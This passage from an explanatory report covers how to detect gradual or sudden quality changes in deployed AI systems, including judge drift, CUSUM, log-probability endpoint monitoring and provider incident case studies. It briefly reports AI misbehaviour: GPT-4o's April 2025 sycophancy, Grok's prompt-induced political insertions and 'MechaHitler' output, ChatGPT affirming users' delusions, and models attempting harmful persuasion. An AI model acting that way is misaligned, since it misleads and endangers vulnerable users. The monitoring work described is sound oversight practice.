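| 0 | 99% | 60.5% |
| 1 | 98% | 36.4% |
| 2 | 97% | 21.8% |
| 3 | 96% | 13.0% |
| 5 | 94% | 4.5% |
| 7 | 92% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 0.5% |

The first one-point drop in per-step reliability lowers task success by 24 points, and the last lowers it by less than half a point. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see a sudden collapse followed by a stable low period, and would look for a cause in the first two weeks. If reliability instead rose from 90% to 99%, the same chart would show almost no change for weeks and then a sharp rise. The shop can avoid this mistake by recording the success rate of single steps as well as whole tasks.

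The formula exaggerates the effect if successes cluster on easy tasks. One agent Bjarnason and colleagues tested solved 34.4% of problems on a single attempt, but only 15.5% on all five attempts. If every problem had been equally hard and every attempt independent, the second figure would have been about 0.5%. The actual figure was higher because the agent solved some problems nearly every time. A real decline would probably be less steep than the one in the table, but it would still look more abrupt in completed tasks than in single steps.

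### A changed test or judge

Many companies use a second language model, called a judge, to grade their system's answers. When a provider replaces the judge, the scores can jump even though the system has not changed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how old and new versions of three judges scored the same research proposals. The new Qwen model was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation. The new Gemma model was stricter on specially constructed proposals, but not clearly so on a wider sample. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, even though it wrote a different and relevant justification for each.

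The shop could correct for a uniformly lenient judge by adjusting the scores, but adjustment wouldn't help if the judge gave nearly everything the same mark, because those scores would no longer separate good answers from bad ones. Even an unchanged judge adds noise. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), a judge twice graded answers based on identical material, and its average relevance scores were 0.49 and 0.41.

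Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, proposes a way to tell whether the judge or the system changed. Before monitoring starts, people grade a fixed set of answers, called anchors. The current judge then regrades these anchors regularly between its normal tasks. Since the anchors never change, a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge.

Li tested this by replacing one Gemini judge with another that raised most scores by 0.02 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 200 anchors and one regrading for every five items, the method detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 anchors and one regrading for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Too few anchors can also lead to a wrong diagnosis. When Li simulated a much harsher judge, the main monitor triggered an alarm well before the sparse anchors did,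 and the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs.

Changes to the test questions cause the same confusion. If staff replace 40 of the shop's 200 requests with harder ones, the score will fall that week. They can keep the scores comparable by running both the old and new sets for a few weeks before retiring the old one.

### The cumulative-sum detector

Once the shop knows how noisy its scores are, it needs a rule for when to investigate. An ordinary significance test is unsuitable if the shop repeats it with every new score, because each repetition adds another chance of a false alarm. When Li repeated such a test after every observation, it raised a false alarm in 75% of the series with no change.

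The cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up shortfalls over time instead of judging each score separately. Researchers in quality control usually credit it to E. S. Page, who published it in 1954. Machine-learning researchers often use it under the name Page–Hinkley test, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) identifies as mathematically equivalent. For a score that should not fall, the rule is:

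S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + m − x_t − k)

Here x_t is the score in week t, m is the normal score, and k is an allowance for small shortfalls. The sum S starts at 0 and cannot go below it, so good weeks do not offset later bad ones. The shop investigates when S reaches a limit h. The table shows a sudden drop of 4 points and a slide of 0.25 points a week, both without noise, using k = 1 and h = 8.

| Week | Shortfall, sudden drop | S, sudden drop | Shortfall, slide | S, slide |
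|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 (alarm) | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | | | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | | | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | | | 2 | 2.5 |
| 10 | | | 2.5 | 5.25 |
| 11 | | | 2.75 | 7 |
| 12 | | | 3 | 9 (alarm) |

The detector catches the sudden drop in week 3. It catches the slide in week 12, when the score is 3 points below normal. The last week in which S was zero roughly marks when the decline began. This works for the sudden drop, but for the slide it points to week 4, a month too late.

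Because of the allowance k, a permanent drop of less than 1 point will never trigger an alarm. The slide won't trigger one either if the shop updates the normal score m to the latest score every four weeks, because the shortfall would then never exceed 1 point and S would stay at zero however far the agent declined. It is safer to keep m fixed until somebody has decided that the new level is acceptable.

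When scores are noisy, raising h reduces false alarms but delays detection, as *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains for deployed models. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem of detecting a changed model behind an API in terms of false alarms and misses. For the shop, if the weekly score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, k = 1 and h = 8 produce a false alarm about once every six and a half years. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the same settings produce one about every ten months, so the null test has to come before choosing k and h.

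Settings that work for one system may fail for another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o mini to detect drift during long conversations. Applied unchanged to two other models, it detected 6 of 18 drifting conversations in one and 1 of 18 in the other. Careful calibration does not guarantee detection either. A calibrated Page–Hinkley test detected Li's slightly more lenient judge in only 8% of runs on one dataset and 40% on the other.

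### Comparing a straight line with a break

An alarm shows that scores have fallen, but not whether they fell gradually or suddenly. To find out, the shop can fit two models to the whole series and compare them. The first is a straight line, with a starting level and a slope. The second is a single break, with a level before, a level after, and the date of the change. For each model, the shop chooses the values that minimize the sum of squared errors (the squared gaps between the model and the data).

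The wrong model can fit surprisingly well. In the earlier example of an abrupt change, the shop had 2 wrong refunds per 100 conversations for five weeks and 11 for the next five. The best straight line through the ten weekly rates rises by 1.4 a week and accounts for 76% of their variation. For the gradual series, which climbs from 2 to 11 in equal steps, the best model with a single jump also accounts for 76%. In both cases, the wrong model leaves only about a quarter of the variation unexplained, and noise can easily hide the pattern in what remains.

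The shop also can't just choose the model with the smaller error, because extra breaks always improve the fit, and a break after every week would fit perfectly. A common solution is the corrected Akaike information criterion, or AICc, which adds a penalty for each fitted value:

AICc = n ln(E/n) + 2p + 2p(p + 1)/(n − p − 1)

Here n is the number of measurements, E is the sum of squared errors, and p is the number of fitted parameters, including one for the size of the noise, so p is 3 for the line and 4 for the single break. The model with the lower AICc is the better choice.

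The last term makes the penalty severe in short series. To beat the line, the break must reduce the squared error by 69% with 8 weekly scores, 45% with 10, 32% with 12, and only 4% with a full year of weekly scores. If the ten weekly refund figures carried random noise with a standard deviation of 3, the break would beat the line only about half the time, even with a real jump from 2 to 11.

Palaeontologists also have to tell slow change from sudden change when they study fossils. Hunt (2008), in *Gradual or pulsed evolution*, turned verbal disputes about the pace of evolution into statistical models that can be tested against each other. One of these models was a random walk, in which each step is random but its effect lasts, so the series can drift a long way without any trend. A deployed system might behave like this if many people make small, unrelated edits to it.

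One disputed fossil series tracks the number of rings on a trilobite, an extinct sea animal. One group of researchers presented it as pulsed change, and a later author cited it as gradual change. Course slides from the Paleontological Society list model weights of 0.505 for a sudden jump, 0.375 for a random walk and 0.119 for a directional trend. *Identification of the mode of evolution in incomplete carbonate successions* explains that such a weight is roughly the probability that a model is the best of those compared. The sudden jump ranked first, but its odds against the other models combined were only about even.

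Longer series can show whether a change was slow or sudden. Donner and Hardy (2015), in *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves*, analysed 25,280 records of people practising mental tasks, each with 500 measurements. Such records look smooth when averaged, but a model with breaks fitted the individual records better than a single smooth curve did, even after a penalty for its extra complexity.

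A shop with ten weekly scores often can't tell whether a drop was gradual or sudden. But if the provider still offers the old model, the shop can run the old and new versions on the same questions this week, several times each. This would show whether switching models caused the drop, whatever pattern the weekly scores follow.

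## Changes made by the provider through new versions, prompts and serving faults

The shop can compare an old model with its replacement only if it knows that the provider has changed it. Providers announce some changes but not others. Outside researchers have tried to detect unannounced changes by sending the same questions to the same models every hour or every day, and companies have published accounts of a few updates that went wrong. Most of the changes they describe began on a particular date, but some took days to reach everyone, and some went unnoticed for weeks.

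### How a model changes under an unchanged name

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, changes the weights gradually, a little at each step. But the provider trains and tests a copy, then sends requests to the copy instead of the original, so customers get all the changes at once.

A provider can also redirect a model name to a different model, even if the name looks permanent. On 29 January 2026, Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which Chauvin and colleagues call an entirely different model.

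Editing the system prompt requires no training and can change every conversation that starts afterwards. Compression changes the weights without retraining. The usual method, quantization, stores each weight with fewer digits so that the model needs less memory and costs less to run. This rounding changes some answers. New chips or software can also change answers, because they may round the same sums differently.

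Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that some providers switch to lighter models at peak hours, or choose a variant according to the request. Switching at peak hours would make quality fall and recover with the time of day, which is neither a gradual trend nor a lasting jump.

A provider may also introduce a change gradually. If it moves a tenth of its traffic to a new version each day, the share of answers from the new version rises steadily for ten days, much as the average did for the ten refund agents.

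### Comparisons of two dates

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. In one test, the models were given 500 primes and 500 non-primes, asked whether each number was prime, and told to think step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

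The result started a dispute about whether GPT-4 had become worse at mathematics or had only changed how it answered. The paper's figures mostly support the second explanation. The June version did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 4. It called almost 99% of the numbers composite, which yields about 50% on a test where half the numbers are prime. It would have scored over 99% on composite numbers alone and about 2% on primes alone. When Chen and colleagues asked for a bare yes or no, even the March version got only 59.6% right, against 51.0% for the June version. So about 24 of the 33 points lost had come from written reasoning that the June version left out.

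A company whose software depended on that reasoning would still have lost it, and chance can't explain the difference. In another test, on counting numbers with a certain arithmetical property, 67.6% of GPT-4's final answers changed between March and June. According to Kaplan, the paper also reports that when a single version was asked again, its answers changed 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. But the prime-number test was an extreme case. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier project, ChatLog, which recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found shifts of mostly less than 5% on common benchmarks.

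The two versions in the study were separate snapshots that OpenAI's API offered side by side, so a customer whose software moved from one to the other got all the changes at once. The study is often cited as evidence of "drift", a word that suggests slow movement.

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, compares how ChatGPT responded on two dates to people who have delusions or believe conspiracy theories. A second language model played the user in 20-turn conversations, each beginning with one of 14 opening messages. Graders counted harmful behaviour, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, and helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or suggesting professional help.

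In early October 2025 they tested gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias that lets developers evaluate ChatGPT's model through the API. They compared their results with mid-August results for the same alias from the benchmark whose method they had borrowed. In August the model showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October helpful behaviour outweighed harmful behaviour by a similar ratio.

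The same judge model graded both tests, and GPT-4o behaved about the same on both occasions, so a difference between the two set-ups is unlikely to have caused the reversal. Two test dates are too few to show whether the model changed overnight or in several updates. Kirgis and colleagues tested an alias that OpenAI could point at new versions, and a test of a frozen snapshot would stay valid for longer. They therefore go too far in concluding that safety testing is "practically for naught" if the deployed model can differ dramatically the next day.

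They also found that GPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat app, and that it suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. A researcher who tests only the API may therefore miss a change that affects millions of people in the app, or report one that app users never experience.

New versions can also make a model safer. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) tested whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro twice during the research, and the three versions date from 25 March, 6 May and 17 June 2025. The paper found that the last version attempted persuasion about 50 percentage points less often than the earlier ones on topics such as committing physical violence. A company that switched directly from the first version to the last would have seen most of that change in one day.

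### Hourly readings from 189 endpoints

Testing a model frequently is expensive if every test is long. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day for $5 a day, and stopped after 40 days. Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper method. They send a model the single letter "x", request one token (a word or piece of a word) in reply, and record the probability the model assigned to each of the top candidates for that token.

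Some APIs return these likelihoods as log probabilities, the natural logarithms of the probabilities. A log probability of 0 means certainty, and each unit below 0 divides the probability by about 2.7. The numbers wobble even if nothing has changed, so Chauvin and colleagues average them over several requests. Their statistic, written here as D, is the average gap between two sets of readings:

D = (1/n) × Σ |a_i − b_i|

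Here n is the number of different tokens seen, a_i is the average log probability of token i in the earlier readings, and b_i is its average in the later ones. If three tokens average −0.5, −1.2 and −3.0 in the earlier readings and −0.5, −2.2 and −5.0 in the later ones, the gaps are 0, 1 and 2, so D is 1. If a token is missing from a reading because it fell out of the top candidates, the method gives it the lowest log probability in that reading.

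Chauvin and colleagues test whether D is larger than chance would produce by pooling the readings, splitting them at random into two groups many times, and counting how often the random groups differ by more than the real ones. In trials on 290 slightly altered copies of five small models, this method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly monitoring would cost about 14 cents a year per model at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for similar monitoring with a set of algebra questions, which was also less accurate.

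They then polled 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and collected over 1.7 million responses. An endpoint is one model served by one provider, so the same model at two providers counts twice. They didn't follow every endpoint for the whole period. Their observations total 42.8 years across all endpoints, an average of about 83 days each.

| Provider | Changes per endpoint per year | Changes detected | Endpoints | Years of observation, all endpoints |
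|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 2.2 | 9 | 14 | 4.1 |
| Lambda | 1.9 | 6 | 18 | 3.2 |
| Azure | 1.3 | 2 | 4 | 1.6 |
| Crusoe | 1.0 | 1 | 4 | 1.1 |
| Nebius | 0.9 | 7 | 36 | 8.2 |
| Chutes | 0.8 | 11 | 71 | 13.0 |
| xAI | 0.4 | 1 | 14 | 2.8 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 0 | 19 | 6.9 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| All | 0.86 | 37 | 189 | 42.8 |

The 37 changes fell on 29 endpoints, and the other 160 showed none. At the average rate, an endpoint would change about once every 14 months. OpenAI's endpoints would have produced about six changes at that rate, and the chance of seeing none would be roughly 0.3%, so their lack of changes is probably not luck. The rates for providers with only one or two years of observation are unreliable.

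Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The hosted version of such a model can change even though the original file stays the same, because the hosting company decides how to compress and run it, and may serve another model instead. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about suspected changes. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

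The method doesn't measure how much a change matters to users. On one Crusoe endpoint, a different token became the most likely reply. On a Chutes endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably reflects a superficial change in how the software turns numbers back into text. The sample also leaves out important companies. Only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned log probabilities, and neither Anthropic nor Google is among the ten providers in the table.

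### Whether the hourly method could detect slow change

The readings appear mostly stable, with occasional jumps. GPT-4.1's log probabilities fluctuated around a steady average for two weeks in August 2025, and most endpoints had no detected change. This fits punctuated equilibrium, but the detection rule would have given much the same results if many endpoints had also been drifting slowly.

For the live endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues used a much less sensitive rule than in their laboratory test. They reported a change only if D was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average over 100 readings, which keeps false alarms rare. But they compared each set of 24 hourly readings only with the 24 immediately before it.

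If a model's log probabilities drifted by 0.02 a day, they would move by 2.4 over 120 days. A change that large would exceed the limit of 1 if it happened overnight, but each day's change is only a fiftieth of the limit. The rule could miss even a much faster drift, because it compares each new value with a recent average, which a steady drift also raises. So the study is good evidence that sudden, unannounced changes happen, but it is not good evidence against slow ones. Comparing each endpoint's first week of stored readings with its last could show whether slow changes occurred. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying the cumulative-sum detector, which adds up small shortfalls.

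Chauvin and colleagues did use a fixed starting point in their follow-up study. They looked for prompts on which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the weights makes the model pick the same one every time. They recorded 50 replies to each of these prompts at the start, then three more a day for 23 days. They found lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints, including Together AI's replacement of the old Mistral model.

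This test compares each day's replies with the first day's, so a slow drift could trigger it. The drift would look like a jump, however, because the replies flip as soon as the tie breaks. This threshold is a property of the test, so a sudden change in the replies doesn't show whether the model changed in one step or in many.

### Chatbot scores over thirty days

Daily answers come closer to what users experience. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) questioned five chatbot configurations twice a day from 13 September to 12 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections. They were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 at two settings. Each scored 40 actions of recent presidents from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the United States, and also scored 15 imaginary reforms. Vasilyev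 used the ordinary chat apps and a new conversation each time.

Drift would make answers given further apart in time differ more, and they did, but only slightly. For the Claude models and Gemini, two answers from the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points on average. Answers from consecutive days differed by another 0.08 to 0.20 points, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the list of actions every day. Extending the interval from one day to 25 added a further 0.06 to 0.14 points. For these models, waiting 25 days changed a score less than asking another company's chatbot on the same day.

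Mistral's curve rose much more, from 0.67 to about 1.0. It rose steadily, even though Mistral's answers changed in a single step on 27 September, when the company moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its app. The average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 characters to 90, the average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a scale of 1 to 5, and the scores moved closer to zero. These levels then held until the end of the month. Anyone who saw only the curve would probably conclude that Mistral was drifting.

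The curve rose steadily even though the answers changed in a single step, after day 14 of 30. This happened because pairs of answers further apart in time were more likely to span the step, which raised their average difference. Only 1 in 29 pairs one day apart spanned it, compared with 20% of pairs five days apart, 50% of pairs ten days apart and 100% of pairs sixteen days apart.

The same effect may explain part of the small rise for Claude Opus 5. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, Opus answered much more neutrally than usual at both settings. At the higher setting, 14.3% of scores were zero on those days, against 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. An unusual day is paired with a normal one in 21% of the pairs one day apart and 56% of the pairs 21 days apart. Gemini's slow rise is better evidence of gradual change, because Vasilyev found no service change there.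 But the chatbots could search the web, so the news may have changed their answers even if the models stayed the same.

Opus returned to normal on 22 September, the day Anthropic released its successor, Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 shows no edit during the month, and Vasilyev doesn't know what caused the episode. On six days, Claude Sonnet 5 also changed: it gave August 2026 instead of January as the end of its training data, wrote comments about 16% longer and rated the reforms as less contested. It went back to its usual answers for one day in the middle of that period. Vasilyev suspects that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

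These temporary switches don't quite fit punctuated equilibrium, in which a system settles into a new pattern and stays there. They also make it hard for outsiders to test whether every large change has a trigger. A customer who finds no trigger for Opus's neutral week can't tell whether there was none or Anthropic didn't publish it.

Longer studies have found both gradual and abrupt changes. In *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) put over 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November 2024. In Vasilyev's summary, they found gradual drift as well as abrupt steps, only some of which coincided with known updates. Vasilyev also cites a 36-week study by Nogueira and colleagues, in which the political answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude moved slightly to the right, often when a new version came out, so the slow trend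 consisted largely of steps.

### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually exact account of what happened.

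| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts sending users to the new version |
| Friday 25 April | The new version reaches all users |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is wrong and edits the system prompt late at night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | The restoration, which takes about 24 hours, is complete |
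| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

The change took about a day to spread, and OpenAI took about three days to recognise it. A customer who tested GPT-4o every Wednesday would have found nothing wrong on 23 April or 30 April. OpenAI quickly reduced the harm through the system prompt, but replacing the model took another day because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

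This sudden change combined several smaller ones. OpenAI routinely tested many minor adjustments to training separately, then combined them in one model. This time they included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Romanelli and Tushman found that small changes in companies did not add up to a fundamental one. In GPT-4o they apparently did, so a company that tests each small change separately can still miss their combined effect.

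Before the release, a few expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. But the standard tests looked good, none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the model liked it. OpenAI released the update, and didn't announce it in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. It has since promised to treat sycophancy as a reason to block a release. According to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so a bad version affects a great many conversations even if it lasts a few days.

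### Edits to Grok's system prompt in 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, changed its behaviour abruptly at least three times in 2025 after someone edited its system prompt. In February, it briefly censored sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that an xAI co-founder blamed an employee who had made the edit without approval.

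In a statement that VentureBeat reprinted, xAI said someone made an unauthorised edit to Grok's instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. The edit directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. Grok then brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about other subjects, including one about a baseball player's salary. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* reports that these replies stopped within a few hours, but that xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day before explaining the cause.

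Because the bot posts in public, its users could see the problem the same day without running tests. A shop's refund agent writes to one customer at a time, so a similar edit might affect hundreds of conversations before anyone compared them.

xAI already had a review process for edits to the prompt, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes its admission that someone had circumvented it. The company promised additional checks, a team to watch for incidents around the clock, and public copies of Grok's system prompts. These measures didn't prevent another failure less than two months later, when Grok called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed a directive from the prompt on Tuesday 8 July. Chauvin and colleagues note that xAI attributed this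 incident to a bad update, not to a rogue employee.

Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their system prompts. If so, the length of a prompt edit is a poor guide to its effect. A company that requires approval for a new model but lets staff reword the prompt freely may miss edits that change the system's behavior substantially.

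### Anthropic's serving faults of August and September 2025

Between early August and early September 2025, many users complained that Claude's answers were getting worse. Anthropic later found three separate faults in the software and machines that serve the model. InfoQ (2025) gives the following details from the company's account.

| Fault | Models affected | Known dates |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to the wrong servers | Claude Sonnet 4 | In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests |
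| Misconfigured servers corrupted the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | 25 to 28 August |
| The same misconfiguration | Sonnet 4 | 25 August to 2 September |
| A compiler bug interfered with the choice of the next token | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes some outputs that contained odd characters or broken code and others that were of lower quality. The faults overlapped in time and affected different models, and Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chips, so two customers with the same complaint might have had different problems. Anthropic wrote that the resulting mix of reports "didn't point to any single cause".

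The corruption fault began and ended on definite dates, but a customer saw only an occasional bad answer. If a request sent to the wrong server was 20 percentage points more likely to fail, Sonnet 4's average success rate would have fallen by only about 3 points, even in the worst hour. The coding agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested varied about that much between identical runs, so a customer could easily have attributed the fall to chance.

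This also helps to explain why the faults were found slowly. OpenAI noticed within days that its model was sycophantic, and all users had that model. Anthropic's faults each affected a fraction of the traffic, and The Decoder reports that the company admitted it took too long to notice them internally. A serious fault in a few per cent of conversations may therefore last longer than a milder one that affects everybody. To find such a fault, the shop would have to track results separately for each model and, where the provider reveals it, each server region or platform, because an overall average dilutes the effect.

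### Similar cases in 2026

The decline of Claude Code in spring 2026 followed much the same course and also had three separate causes. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) states that the company had resolved all three problems by 20 April, 47 days after the earliest change. Anthropic published its findings three days later.

The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, but not the API. Hourly tests of the same model through the API would not have detected them. A company that buys a finished agent therefore has to test that agent, even if someone else already monitors the model inside it.

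Providers do not fully explain every case. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) announced an investigation of a potential problem affecting three parts of the company's API. Eight minutes later, OpenAI had given no cause or starting time, so customers would have had to use their own records to work out which of the morning's conversations to recheck.

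## Changes in the world around a fixed model

A model can get worse even if its provider never updates it, because correct answers change. Until the end of 2024, German tenants who wanted to object to an eviction notice had to send a signed letter. Since 1 January 2025, an email has been enough. A model that learned the old rule may still recommend a letter, which became wrong advice overnight. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) tests language models on this rule and others like it. Other changes in the world take a decade to reduce a model's accuracy by a comparable amount.

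### Changes in the inputs and in the correct answers

Researchers write X for what goes into a model and Y for the correct answer. For the shop's refund agent, X is the customer's message and order record, and Y is whether the shop owes a refund. P(X) is how often each kind of request arrives. P(Y given X) is the chance that the shop owes a refund for a given kind of request.

If the shop starts selling furniture, P(X) changes, because customers write about missing screws and scratched tables. The refund rules stay the same, so accuracy falls only if the agent handles the new messages badly. If the shop shortens its return period from 60 days to 30, P(Y given X) changes. A request on day 45 no longer qualifies for a refund, so the agent will wrongly approve every such request until somebody updates its instructions.

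Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, use "covariate shift" for a change in P(X) alone and "distributional shift" or "real concept drift" for a change in P(Y given X). *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022) lists at least seven names for the second kind of change. The distinction matters because the shop can detect a change in P(X) by counting its requests, whereas detecting a change in P(Y given X) requires somebody to work out the correct answers.

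The share of positive cases can change too, which *Key Technology Considerations in Developing and Deploying Machine Learning Models* calls prior probability shift. Suppose the shop also runs a detector for fraudulent refund claims. It flags 80% of the fraudulent claims (its sensitivity) and leaves 90% of the honest ones alone (its specificity). If p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, the share of flags that are correct is:

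0.8p / (0.8p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Fraudulent claims per 1,000 | Fraudulent claims flagged | Honest claims flagged | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |

When fraud falls from 10% of claims to 5%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 47% to 30%. The detector still catches the same proportion of fraud, but staff who check its flags would probably think it had deteriorated. The share of correct flags varies smoothly with the fraud rate, so it changes as quickly or as slowly as fraud does.

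The same calculation applies to predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* covers 31,951 hospital stays, of which 3.3% involved sepsis. The model had a sensitivity of 62% and a specificity of 87.6%, and 14.5% of its alerts were correct. If sepsis became half as common while sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about 8% of alerts would be correct.

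### Four patterns of drift

Concept drift is the general term for changes like these, and researchers usually distinguish four patterns. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) illustrates them with a woman who reads the news. Drift is sudden when her interests change because she has to write an article about meat prices in New Zealand. It is gradual when she thinks more and more about buying a flat and reads a growing share of property news alongside her usual topics. In incremental drift, the old pattern itself passes through intermediate forms, and in recurring drift, an earlier pattern comes back.

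Gradual and incremental drift are easy to confuse because their averages can be identical. Suppose the shop's customers return items worth $20 in week 1 and $200 in week 5.

| Pattern | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | All $20 | All $20 | All $200 | All $200 | All $200 |
| Incremental | All $20 | All $65 | All $110 | All $155 | All $200 |
| Gradual | All $20 | A quarter $200, the rest $20 | Half and half | Three quarters $200 | All $200 |
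| Recurring | All $20 | All $200 | All $20 | All $200 | All $20 |

Inputs that change at the same average rate can change an agent's behavior either abruptly or gradually. Suppose the average refund request rises by $45 a week under both incremental and gradual drift, and the agent passes every refund above $50 to staff. Under incremental drift, it passes on no requests in week 1 and all of them in week 2, while under gradual drift the share it passes on rises by 25 percentage points each week.

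### Simulated ageing on 32 datasets

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, measured how the errors of fixed models grow with age. They used 15 datasets on flight delays at US airports, 11 on share prices, four on waiting times in hospital clinics and two on the weather in Basel. They tried four kinds of model on each dataset (a linear regression, a neural network and two methods that combine many decision trees), for 128 pairs of model and dataset. They trained each model on one year of data, tested it on data from a randomly chosen later date, and divided its squared error by the error at the time of training. They repeated this many times with different dates.

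Performance deteriorated over time in 91% of the pairs, but the pattern varied. Some errors grew steadily and occasionally shrank again. Some models stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly. In other cases the typical error hardly changed while the gap between good and bad runs widened, so a chart of the median would have hidden the problem. Errors in some flight and hospital data rose and fell every 365 days, although the raw data showed no obvious seasonal pattern.

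The abrupt failures are the most surprising, because Vela and colleagues deliberately chose datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity being predicted. One neural network worked well for about a year before its errors rose sharply, but a linear regression trained and tested on the same data stayed accurate throughout. Vela and colleagues conclude that the causes of ageing lie in the models, not the data.

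A frozen model's average error depends on the inputs it receives and their correct answers, so if neither changed, the error could only fluctuate by chance. Slow drift can expose a weakness that one model has and another lacks. A random forest, for instance, averages outcomes from its training data, so it can't predict a share price above the highest one it was trained on. It may predict well while a share climbs slowly towards that price, but beyond it, the error grows with each new record high.

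The 91% isn't a forecast for deployed systems either, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out for tools that analyse tissue samples. The study that produced the figure simulated its deployments, drew 26 of its 32 datasets from flights or shares, and included no language models. It is better evidence that time courses vary than of how common each one is.

### Sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic

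Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores patients' risk of sepsis from their electronic records and alerts staff when the score is high. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) counted the model's alerts from November 2019 to April 2020 and aligned each hospital's counts by the week of its first COVID-19 case.

| Weeks after first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Patients with an alert |
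|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 10,302 | 881 | 9% |
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
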